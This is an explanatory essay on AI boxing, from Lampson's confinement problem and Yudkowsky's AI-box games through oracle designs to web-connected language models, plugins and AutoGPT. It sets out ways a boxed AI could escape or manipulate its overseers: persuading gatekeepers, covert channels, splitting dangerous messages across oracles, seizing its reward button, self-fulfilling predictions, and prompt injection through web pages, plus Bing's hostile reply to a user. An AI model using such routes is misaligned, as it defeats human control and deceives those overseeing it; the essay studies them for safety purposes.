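# AI boxing and the meme of its abandonment

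## What was the proposal to keep an AI in a box, and could a guard be talked into opening it?

AI boxing is the proposal to isolate a powerful AI until its builders judge it safe, letting it affect the world only through a narrow, monitored channel. In the usual version, the AI runs on sealed hardware with no network connection and communicates with a few people through a single text channel. The gatekeeper is the person who talks to the AI and can release it.

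Making sure that a machine cleverer than its makers wants what they want is an unsolved problem. A box appeals largely because it seems to let them build the machine first and examine its intentions afterwards. Members of futurist mailing lists argued about this around 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned the argument into a live contest in 2002, and in 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the case of a boxed AI that only answers questions. "We'll keep it in a box" became a joke after developers started connecting language models to the web and to other software in 2023.

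A box can fail because the AI gets through the barrier, for example by exploiting a software flaw, or because it talks the gatekeeper into letting it out. *AI boxing containment*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place, names the same two problems and says a box is unlikely to hold such an AI in the long term.

### Sealing a program in

Computer scientists were studying how to confine programs decades before there was an AI that needed confining. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program written by someone else. The customer wants the program to do its job and report back without passing anything to anyone else, including the program's author. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

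A program could leak data through files and messages, but also in less obvious ways. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could also hold a file open or leave it closed while a second program, belonging to its author, tries to open the same file. A failed attempt reads as a one and a successful attempt as a zero, and with two more files serving as clocks, the two programs can pass a steady stream of bits. Or it could switch between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that a program elsewhere on the machine picks up the message from changes in the system's speed. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information at all.

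Lampson's rule for complete confinement was that the confined program must never call any other program. He rejected it as "quite impractical", because even the operating system's routine sharing of processor time can leak information. The alternative was to trust the operating system and block every channel through it, but Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested limiting the rate at which bits could get out instead.

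This applies only partly to AI. Lampson's program has an accomplice outside listening for the signal, and a boxed AI may have none. More importantly, Lampson deliberately lets the program tell its caller anything, because its purpose is to report to the caller. A boxed AI's caller is the gatekeeper, so even a box that fully met Lampson's standard would let the AI talk to the one person who can release it.

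The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a machine could use that remaining channel to escape. He was answering the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in their own house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. (At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner is about five minutes for the masters.) Given years to plan, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

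Vinge's argument is an analogy and offers no mechanism. It assumes that the prisoner understands the world outside and that the masters act on what it tells them. The second assumption is hard to reject, because the reason to have such a prisoner is to act on its advice. Vinge also considered confinement by rules built into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the dangerous models.

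### The argument on the mailing lists

By 2000 the dispute had reached the Extropians list, where enthusiasts for radical technology argued about superhuman AI. On 2 October James Rogers (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, complained that the people planning such an AI were grossly careless about how they would deploy it. He wanted them to treat deployment like a military operation, with contingency plans, and to put hard limits on the AI's resources until those plans were ready. He had not yet seen a convincing argument that this could not work, since an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else. He also thought a constrained AI would be extremely useful, perhaps enough to pay for moving people off the planet before anyone released an unconstrained one.

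Dan Fabulich (2000), replying under the same title a few hours later, joked about the AI that hacks its way out with an LED and a ballpoint pen, but he took persuasion more seriously. He argued that the AI would not have to win over the people in the room, because its case for freedom might reach a wider public that was easier to sway. He found it hard to picture a liberal democracy holding a captive that kept begging for a little monitored access ("Just a web browser!"). He granted that cutting off all communication would work, but said the owners would then have "a giant space heater" and might as well switch it off.

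A boxed AI is worth the trouble only if it produces something useful, and a person has to consider whatever it produces. This is a real difficulty for boxing, and better locks don't solve it. Deciding whether to release the AI raises the same difficulty. As Yudkowsky summarised the position he was attacking, the builders would hold the AI until it convinced them that it was "Friendly", his word for an AI with benevolent goals. That plan needs a gatekeeper who can be persuaded by conversation, which is a weakness a hostile AI could exploit.

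### The AI-box experiment

People who favoured boxing replied that the gatekeeper can always say no. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to the Extropians list on 6 July, presented the disagreement as a dialogue that he expected readers to recognise. One speaker proposes sealed hardware. The other replies that a "transhuman" AI, meaning one well beyond human intelligence, would talk its way out, since humans are not secure. The first can't imagine anything that even such an AI could say to change his mind once he had decided not to let it out. The second then proposes a test in which they meet in a private chat channel for at least two hours, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays him $10.

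Yudkowsky had by then run the test twice, playing the AI both times, and both gatekeepers let the AI out. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, for $10, and David McFadzean in July, for $20. According to Yudkowsky's later account, McFadzean knew that Russell had given in but did not regard that as proof of anything. When a list member assumed that two hours had been enough for the McFadzean session, Yudkowsky replied that it had taken "around four hours total, I think". The gatekeeper had to listen for only two hours, and McFadzean chose to stay for the rest.

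The players had settled only two rules in advance, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol for future games and said he had followed its rules for the AI player in both. The AI player may lie and use any argument, however unscrupulous, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as $100 after the game. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides on it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count.

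Under Yudkowsky's rules, the gatekeeper also does not lose by falling for a Trojan horse, such as accepting a complicated blueprint for a nanotechnology device or giving the AI an internet connection that can only request web pages. Yet as early as 2002, he wrote that a real AI could "obviously" use either to get loose.

The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time and may not go off to listen to music, but can otherwise do almost anything. The gatekeeper can argue badly, drop out of character, or reject every point without giving a reason, and also has the final say in any dispute about the rules. However, the gatekeeper cannot stall the game with impossible demands. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer in exchange for release, the AI's player can type that here is the cure, and both players treat it as real. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead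 a week.

The AI's player supplies the result of every test, a rule that favors the AI more than it may appear to. A gatekeeper who claims to have tried the cancer cure and watched the patients die has broken the rules, and one who inspects the AI's source code sees whatever the AI's player says is there. Yudkowsky justified this by arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and fake the appearance of its own thoughts. He may be right, but builders who box an AI in order to study it are counting on learning something it didn't choose to tell them. The game assumes from the start that they can't, so it tests what a gatekeeper does when conversation is the only evidence.

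Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. When a list member asked for the transcripts, Yudkowsky refused, saying that readers would conclude they would never have fallen for that. If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves they were safe. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a joking reference to the password that gives total control of a computer. The closest he has come to explaining how he did it was some years later, when he said that there was no clever trick and he had done it "the hard way".

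### What the runs are worth

Yudkowsky played three more games, which he never added to the page with the protocol. An unsigned wiki article called *AI-box experiment*, the fullest hostile treatment, reproduces his account of them. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars, in one example $5,000, if he could get out. They seemed to him more curious than truly convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he won the first game and lost the next two. He stopped there because, he wrote, "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose".

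The AI was therefore released in three of the five games. Critics have noted that this happened in both games where the gatekeeper stood to gain $10 or $20, but in only one of the three where thousands were at stake. The gatekeeper who gave in during the third game has said that he intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious motive outside the game. Russell Wallace, one of the two who refused to release the AI, said he had treated release as a serious question but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

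Five games are too few to show that a guard with something to lose is safe. If the stakes made no difference, and three of the five gatekeepers were going to give way regardless, both of the low-stakes games would still end in release three times in ten. Even if the five were a random sample of gatekeepers, which they were not, three releases would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Money is also an imperfect stand-in for real danger. A gatekeeper who comes to believe, inside the story, that releasing the AI would save millions of lives still has a private reason to refuse if it costs $5,000. A guard facing a real AI would have real reasons both to release it and to refuse, and the AI could make real offers.

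Other people have played since, mostly under the same secrecy. A player who goes by Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI, reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and by the end of 2013 had reported three wins and three losses overall. Tuxedage looked for whatever would work on the particular opponent, relying mostly on "emotional trickery", and did not believe in a universal trigger for controlling people. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper describes dismissing a challenge from a player called Ra because losing seemed impossible. These accounts make it harder to attribute the early results to something peculiar to Yudkowsky. They don't show how often the AI wins, because nobody knows how many uneventful games went unreported.

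Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians list, pointed out a different weakness within two days of the announcement. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Finney (2002) was impressed and said he would never have believed it, but he wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted the AI kept in the box at all. He proposed that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and supply reasons to hold out. Yudkowsky liked the idea and put it on his page.

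Finney's worry is stronger because the early gatekeepers came from a small circle of people who took superhuman AI seriously. One argument on the wiki article's list of tactics would work on them and on hardly anyone else. It says that the gatekeeper should let the AI out because a win for the AI will draw attention to the danger of AI. A gatekeeper could accept this and type that he was releasing the AI, while still being quite sure that he would never free a real one. It isn't clear whether the ban on real-world inducements covers this argument. The main problem with the secrecy is that nobody outside the games can tell whether anyone used it.

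The same article questions whether superior intelligence helps much with persuasion. It argues that people cling to dogmas against overwhelming argument, and that reasoning with a two-year-old who wants a cookie is useless. The second example is weaker than it looks, because parents steer two-year-olds all day, mostly without winning the argument. The article's stronger point is that the game leaves out ordinary security lapses and outright deception, which may be the larger danger. Yudkowsky left these out deliberately and said so. His own example was a real AI that could get out by persuading a night janitor who has a mobile phone.

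Yudkowsky never presented the games as a measurement, and on his page he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". When Michael Wiik called the exercise ridiculous and asked what it could prove, Yudkowsky answered that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine anything an AI might say to change their minds, and that the point was to show that they were wrong. Even one release is good evidence of that, because Russell couldn't imagine being persuaded either, and a human being with a keyboard persuaded him. A refusal is weaker evidence that a guard could contain a real AI, because resisting Yudkowsky for two hours is much easier than resisting something far cleverer for months. The games therefore give people a reason not to feel safe just because they can't imagine being persuaded. They don't show that every guard would fail, and still less that a box is useless against an AI of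 roughly human ability.

Colin Hales raised a different objection, that an AI able to understand its guard well enough to argue its way out would never have been truly boxed. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to propose exposing the AI to the outside world during training and boxing it afterwards. Language models fit that description fairly well, since they learn from enormous quantities of human writing before anyone decides what to connect them to.

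### A gatekeeper without the key

The obvious fix is to avoid having one person both talk to the AI and hold sole power to release it. Anders Sandberg (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, suggested playing the game with a committee of gatekeepers, and perhaps an audience. Yudkowsky also listed several such variants. In one, each committee member is physically able to free the AI but is authorized to do so only jointly with the others, and the AI may speak to any of them in private. He said he had no time to run these variants, so his five games tested a lone guard with sole authority, an arrangement few security professionals would choose.

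In June 2001 Jimmy Wales had already proposed a visitor who couldn't open the box, on SL4, another mailing list devoted to superhuman AI. He imagined going in armed to talk to the AI for half an hour, with no way to release it whatever it told him. Carl Feynman replied with a way the AI could get out without anyone losing their mind to a text terminal. He wrote that keeping an AI in a box for good is easy, but a useful jail needs a way to let the prisoner out. In his scenario, the first visitor leaves with stock tips that make him a billionaire, the second with advice that saves her marriage, and another with the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI is always charming and never asks for anything. Soon the billionaire is offering five billion dollars to have it run a fund, the drug researcher wants it to have a laboratory, and there is a crowd on the lawn. Even if the gatekeeper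 refuses, the board of directors, the government, or an employee who has walked off with a backup tape might let the AI out.

In Feynman's story the AI gets out because it is good at its job, and committee rules do little to prevent that. J. Andrew Rogers (2004), in *Re: AI timeframes*, another message to SL4, reached a similar conclusion from economics, although he thought AI somewhat more controllable than others on the list did. He wrote that an AI, like money, has no value unless you use it. If an owner keeps his AI secret and tightly controlled, he argued, a more aggressive rival will eventually build a stronger one and overtake him. To stay ahead, the owner has to let his AI grow as fast as it can, and soon he can't control it. Rogers expected the average outcome to be almost the same either way.

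## Would an AI that only answers questions be safe?

The AI in Feynman's story escaped by giving good advice to people who were free to act on it. Bostrom coined "oracle AI" for a system that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom asked whether builders could keep such a system safe and still get useful answers from it, and whether that would be easier than making a freely acting AI safe.

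They assumed a convenient design in which the oracle runs on one physical machine and its operators can switch it off or restore it to an earlier state. Its background knowledge sits in a separate store that it can read but not change, so the operators can withhold whole subjects and test it on the rest. (Language models have no such separate store, because the same billions of numbers hold their knowledge and produce their answers.) The paper then went through ways of controlling the oracle, grouped into capability control, motivational control, and checks and balances.

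### Limiting what an oracle can do

Capability control means limiting what an AI can do, know or say, regardless of its goals. The simplest form is physical isolation in a box, perhaps with shielding against radio signals. The paper recommends this for every oracle but describes it as insufficient, because the oracle's answers must still leave the box.

Operators can also limit how much information the answers carry. If the oracle may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most log2(3) bits, about 1.58. A thousand answers then carry at most about 1,585 bits, or roughly 200 bytes, which is enough for a couple of sentences of English. An oracle would have to answer about five billion questions to smuggle out a one-gigabyte program at that rate. Lampson suggested much the same approach for leaks that nobody could close, and it works well against hidden messages.

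Limiting the number of bits an oracle can send does much less to reduce its influence. The number of bits measures how many different messages the oracle could have sent, not how much people do in response. If a government asks whether its neighbour is about to attack, a false "yes" takes fewer than two bits but could lead the government to attack first.

Another precaution is to restore the oracle to the same saved state after every answer. It then has no memory of the questioner, and can't build trust over several weeks or adjust a plan as it goes. However, the questioner still remembers earlier answers and can be influenced by them. Copies with the same aims could also each contribute a piece of something harmful without remembering the others.

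A more ambitious idea is to keep the AI from learning that there is an outside world. Its builders would run it in a simulated world and watch how it behaved before deciding whether to trust it. But watching the AI lets information out of the simulation, and the AI can learn about its designers from every design choice they made. Removing these clues would also make the AI useless, because an AI that knows nothing of human biology can't help with human disease. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned against relying naively on virtual worlds. Virtual worlds make more sense for early systems that are unlikely to realize they are in one.

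### Shaping what it wants and checking what it says

Motivational control means shaping what an AI wants so that it does not try to do harm. The obvious method is to reward the oracle for good answers during training. But the reward has to come from something physical, such as a person pressing a button, and a clever enough system might get more reward by seizing the button than by answering well. Even without access to the button, it may learn to give answers that its judges like rather than true ones.

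A subtler method aims to make the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers. A random device occasionally erases an answer before it reaches a person. The designers add a compensating term to the oracle's goals so that it expects the same payoff whether or not the device erases the answer. The oracle then gains nothing from its effect on readers, so it has no reason to tailor its answers to influence them. The 2012 paper treats motivational control as promising, but premature until researchers understand AI motivation better.

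Checks and balances use people or other AIs to catch an oracle that has gone wrong. Suppose operators pick 1,000 answers at random, investigate each one thoroughly and find none false. If a fraction *p* of all the answers were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. The operators can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the answers are false, which still allows about 3,000 false answers in a million.

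Random checks are good at catching an oracle that is often wrong, but a hostile oracle might be right nearly all the time and need only one lie. If it lied once in a million answers, a random check of 1,000 of them would have one chance in a thousand of including the lie. Checking also requires questions that somebody can settle independently, and an oracle that can't tell which answers people will check. The paper treats such methods as insufficient on their own.

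### The usefulness dilemma

A more general argument against boxing underlies all these methods. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states it clearly. The argument starts from the premise behind Fabulich's space heater, that an AI with no effect on the world is useless.

The next premise is that any useful answer affects the world, because it is useful only if somebody acts differently as a result. A further premise is that people want a superintelligence for what they can't work out themselves, so they will often act on answers they don't fully understand. The page gives the example of an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to turn its advice into miraculous new technology. Alice ends up carrying out many steps whose purpose she can't see, so the AI is acting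 in the world through her. According to the argument, people therefore lose the safety of the box as soon as they get any use out of the AI.

Alice may firmly refuse to release the AI and still build whatever it designs. Unlike in Yudkowsky's games, the AI doesn't have to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reply that people can choose their questions. They can ask narrow questions whose answers they can check, and act on those answers only in ways they can reverse. If an oracle finds the prime factors of a 600-digit number, anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying them together. This removes the premise about not understanding, because people can know that the factors are correct without knowing how or why the oracle found them.

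The reply becomes weaker as the questions become more valuable. The book's website compares checking a superintelligence's invention to checking a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick you. The checker has to establish that the machine does what its maker promised and nothing else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long study of how people might safely use AI systems that only predict, is sceptical even of accepting only machine-checkable proofs. It argues that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they want from a powerful AI, and that the checking process is likely to have its own weaknesses, especially if a person ever reads the output.

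The dilemma seems overstated to the extent that it treats every effect as a loss of control. A correct factorisation has an effect, but it is hard to see how it lets the AI act through anyone. The argument is about right when the answer is a design for a new organism or an economic plan for a whole country. People face something closer to a trade-off than a dilemma, and unfortunately the answers they would value most tend to be the more dangerous ones.

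### A discouraging exercise, and a forecast

"Thinking Inside the Box" (2012) calls its own survey of control methods a "generally discouraging exercise", but concludes that an oracle is an easier problem than a free AI. Builders of a free AI have to worry about everything it might do, whereas the box can help limit an oracle's actions, leaving its builders to worry mainly about what it might say. Even so, the abstract says only that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

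*Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong's wiki, describes the view that a goal-directed oracle can do so much through its answers that it is safe only if its goals fully match human ones. On this view, anyone able to build such an oracle could build a benevolent free AI instead, so the oracle would save no work. This objection is serious for an oracle that will answer anything, but weaker for one that gets only narrow questions, because its builders don't have to specify all of human values to have it factor numbers.

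Like J. Andrew Rogers on SL4, the paper also predicted that competition would reward builders who skimp on precautions. A team that resets its oracle after each answer and checks the answer before acting will be slower than a team that asks broad questions and acts on the answers without checking them. Better methods of control help with this only if a team can use them without losing the race.

### Oracles with nothing to gain

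Armstrong kept working on the idea of an oracle that doesn't care whether anyone reads its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would lead to its release. They proposed two designs that they considered safe and useful even in that case.

Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. Someone asks it to predict a quantity *F*, such as a share price in three months' time, and it gives an answer *o*. With some small probability, an "erasure" event *E* occurs, in which the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic grader then waits to see what *F* turns out to be, and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward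 is:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate, such as −(F − o)², the negative squared error. The expected reward is then the probability of erasure multiplied by the average score in the cases where erasure happens. The oracle can't alter that probability, so its best answer is the average value of *F* in those cases, written E(F | E). Nobody reads the answer in those cases, and the reward is zero when someone does read it, so the oracle can't increase its reward by influencing a reader, even by persuading them to let it out of the box.

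This also removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. An ordinary oracle's prediction that a company will collapse may cause the collapse, and the oracle is then rewarded for accuracy. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which diagrams what influences what in AI designs, attributes the improvement to the reward no longer depending on what happens in the actual world, where people read the answer.

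Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem, training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company due to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. A self-fulfilling forecast for the same company would be 10.5, since predicting 10.5 makes it earn exactly that. The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the cases where people saw the prediction, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw its output. That is an honest answer to a slightly different question from the one most users have in mind.

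The design also restricts what people can ask, since somebody has to be able to grade an erased answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment whenever the answer is erased, without having seen it. They can't put the same question to a second oracle instead, because the first would anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

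Armstrong later offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, he reported that the best suggestions for the counterfactual design were to have the oracle predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. The oracle could then supply the result, and people would have to do the work only when an erasure occurred.

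In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) objected to calling the design safe. The reward rule describes what the designers want the oracle to pursue, but training may produce a system that pursues something else. It might, for example, care about how later copies of itself do, which would give it a reason to escape after all. In *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, a discussion also from 2019, one commenter argued that the design only moves the difficulty to the automatic grader, which now has to withstand a superintelligence while nobody is allowed to look. This is a fair criticism, although a program that subtracts one number from another is probably easier to defend than a human gatekeeper.

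Another problem is that a predictor asked what people would have written may predict an AI's writing instead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that in 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from exceptional human players, whereas by 2022 it almost certainly involved a program. Similarly, if someone asks a predictor for next year's complete solution to AI safety, the most likely author may be another AI, possibly a malign one trying to manipulate its readers. The predictor would then output its best guess at the manipulative text, even though it had no bad intentions of its own. The paper concludes that when predicting such futures, "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe".

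The other 2017 design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its operators believe to be harmless. People do read these answers, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next. It must maximize its reward for the current question only, or it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Two oracles can cause the same problem if operators split a question between them. For example, operators who trust messages of up to five bits but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Unless the operators can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

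Its main weakness is the same as throttling's. An oracle asked to pick next week's best-performing share from a list may pick the one that investors will rush to buy because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke accepted this and advised against asking questions where naming an unlikely possibility can make it likely. Operators therefore have to work out beforehand which questions those are.

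### Building a predictor instead of confining an agent

These designs assume that the oracle has goals and try to leave it nothing to gain outside the box. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposed building a system with no goals in the world. This "Scientist AI" has one part that forms theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities. It is meant to help human scientists, check the actions that other AIs propose, and help researchers build more advanced AI safely. To guard against hidden aims, it can make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, which is close to the idea behind the counterfactual oracle.

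Yudkowsky argued long ago that any oracle, an AI meant only to answer questions, will behave like an agent, because finding correct beliefs means searching through a vast number of incorrect ones. A system that searches hard enough would benefit from more computing power, and might take apart everything outside the box to get it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that predicting an action's consequences is different from choosing the action for its consequences. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers are never used as a reward in that training run. The data also distinguish claims from facts. A web page stating that the Earth is flat is entered as "this source said so", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to let it explain what people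 say, including their lies and ambitions, without learning to talk like them. They contrast their approach with the 2012 approach of containing a superintelligence that already exists. In theirs, the AI is trained inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

The paper also proves that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with roughly the same training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if one in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million, but the proof doesn't supply those numbers. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance, and that C is small because training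 never rewards consequences. Both claims are plausible, but a critic who thinks that goals emerge in any sufficiently capable system will dispute them. The paper also concedes that the predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and it sets requirements for sorting claims from facts but doesn't provide a finished method.

Even if all of this works, people may not use the predictor only to answer questions. *AI Safety* (2026) places it inside a larger system to supervise AIs that act. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would estimate the likely consequences. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent, and that the safety of such an agent is a separate problem. Building one would not be hard, because a predictor that can estimate the results of each possible action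 already does most of the reasoning an agent needs. Somebody would only have to write a loop that uses the predictor to choose the action that best serves a goal and then carries it out.

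## What did developers connect in 2023, and how did the joke arise?

In March 2023 a lone developer published a loop much like the one that would turn a predictor into an agent, using an ordinary language model as the predictor. Developers had by then been connecting such models to the web for more than a year, cautiously at first.

### A browser that could only read

In December 2021, OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, described an early example of a language model connected to the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser and trained it to answer questions with references. The project came partly out of concern about safety, because a person can check a claim against a quoted source much more easily than judge it unaided. The idea came from Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, two AI alignment researchers.

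The model had live web access during both training and use, but it could only send queries to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and follow existing links. It could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues wrote that if it could, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score, so a model that happened to do this would probably learn to repeat it without anyone teaching it to.

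The WebGPT paper described the risk as very low, because the browser had no forms and the model seemed far too weak to get around that. But it argued that as models' capabilities increased, "so should the burden of proof of safety" for giving them web access, even in training. It also suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access early.

### Bing, GPT-4 and the plugins

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) opened a limited preview of a new Bing, which combined a chatbot with the search engine. The company described the underlying model only as a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. It was an early version of GPT-4. The chatbot read search results and wrote answers. It could provide links for booking a trip, but users had to make the booking themselves.

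The chatbot could cause trouble just by reading the web. When the chatbot, also known as Sydney, found that a user had posted its confidential rules on Twitter, it called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected this and many similar exchanges in *AI #1*, along with a long comment by the essayist Gwern. As far as Gwern knew, this was the first time the public could use a powerful language model with live access to a search engine that covered social media. He argued that such a model may follow instructions on a web page as well as pick up facts from it, so searching amounts to "downloading random new unsigned blobs of code from the Internet" and running them. Users were also posting the chatbot's strangest replies, which it could then find and imitate.

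Most of the old debate about boxes concerned what an AI might send out, but much of Bing's trouble involved the input it received. Bing also wrote threats, but John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that a model can write a threat without planning anything. Microsoft responded to Bing's behavior by limiting users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day.

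OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March, with no web access and little knowledge of anything after September 2021. Nine days later, the company announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the model use outside services. In *23rd March 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought plugins could launch a thousand startups or make those companies obsolete.

To make a plugin, a company writes a file describing what its service does and how a program can call it. If a user turns the plugin on, ChatGPT gives the model this description along with the conversation. The model can then call the service and use the response in its answer.

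OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, described different limits for different tools. The browser could make only GET requests, which ask a website to send a page, so it couldn't submit forms. OpenAI said this reduced some risks without eliminating them. Even a browser that only fetches pages can pass information to whoever runs the site, because the address of a page can carry a message. Yudkowsky had warned in 2002 that a real AI could escape through a connection of this kind.

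The code interpreter let the model write Python programs and run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI blocked internet access from the sandbox so the code would not have "unintended side-effects in the real world". This made the tool less useful, but the company called it "the right initial tradeoff".

Twelve other organisations supplied the first third-party plugins, which could, for example, order groceries or book a table. One of the twelve was Zapier, which connects apps to each other. According to the newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023), ChatGPT could now carry out more than 50,000 actions in over 5,000 apps through Zapier, including updating and writing data. So although ChatGPT couldn't submit a form in its own browser, it could change things in a user's accounts if the user allowed it.

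OpenAI acknowledged that plugins might take "harmful or unintended actions" and make fraud easier. Before the launch, testers it had asked to attack the system found ways to send fraudulent and spam emails and to bypass safety restrictions. They also succeeded with prompt injection, which hides instructions to the model in text it will read. OpenAI said these attacks worked on plugins released without safeguards, and that it was using the findings to restrict risky behaviour. It gave access to a small group first. It did not say what finding would have stopped the launch, although a rising burden of proof would seem to require such a standard. Mowshowitz reported that people had already found more than 80 unannounced plugins, and could use them because the only checks ran on the user's side.

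Mowshowitz was alarmed, but he argued that most of the danger already existed. OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send text to a model and receive its reply. Any programmer could already write a program that acted on those replies. Plugins mainly made this easier for people who couldn't code and for companies that wanted to build such links. He worried that everyone would get into bad habits. At first he had missed that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise when to call a plugin, which an outside programmer couldn't easily do.

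This seems right, and it makes the plugin announcement less of a turning point than it looked. The early results were also undramatic. In *AI #13*, a later instalment of his digest, Mowshowitz reported that some readers had used the Zapier link and found it harmless, though he hadn't "dared" to try it himself.

### AutoGPT and how a scaffold works

On 30 March, a week after the plugin announcement, Toran Bruce Richards, who posts as Significant Gravitas, announced AutoGPT, which showed how much a programmer could do with the API alone. "You can now give the AI whatever task you like!" he wrote in the post, which Gabor Soter reproduced in his newsletter.

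AutoGPT is an agent scaffold, a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions it proposes. The user first sets goals. In an example from Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT*, an agent named Chef-GPT had to find an original recipe for an upcoming event, such as Easter, and save it as a file. The scaffold sends the goals to the model with a list of available commands, such as searching the web or writing a file. The model replies with its "thoughts", "reasoning" and "criticism", and proposes a command. Chef-GPT's first "thought" was to search for upcoming events. The scaffold runs the search and sends the results back to the model, which proposes the next command. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops the program.

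The model produces only text, and the scaffold does everything else. OpenAI had made the same point in its plugin announcement, which said that following the instructions in a model's text requires "another process". Isolating a model therefore depends largely on the programs around it, which anyone with API access can write.

By default, AutoGPT's user acted as a kind of gatekeeper. According to the project's instructions, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the user typed "y" to approve each command, or added a number to approve several in a row. A "continuous mode" removed these approvals, and the user could switch it on by adding one word when starting the program. Richards advised against using it, warning that the AI might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Unlike the guard in Yudkowsky's game, the user could hand over control out of impatience, without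 being persuaded by the AI.

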